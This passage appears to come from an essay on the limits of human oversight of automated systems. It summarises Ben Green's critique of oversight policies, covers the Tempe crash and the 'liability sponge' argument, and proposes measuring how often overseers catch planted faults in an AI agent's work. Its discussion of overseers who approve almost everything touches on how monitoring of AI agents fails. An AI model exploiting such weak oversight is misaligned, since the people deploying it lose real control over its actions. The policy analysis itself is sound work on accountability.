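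In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the overseer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

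After the Tempe crash, blame shifted to the operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin calls such an operator a "liability sponge" and argues that a law requiring a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to fail. He proposes that, after an unexplained harm, the law should presume the developer negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would move some of the burden to the party that can redesign the system, but a developer might meet the standard on paper while its overseers still approve almost everything.

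Green's demand for evidence is harder to satisfy with paperwork. To meet it, the company deploying an agent could report how often its overseers catch planted faults and how often they raise false alarms. If they caught only one fault in seven, the company would have to justify the agent's access on other grounds, such as backups, deletion protection or limits on what the agent can reach.
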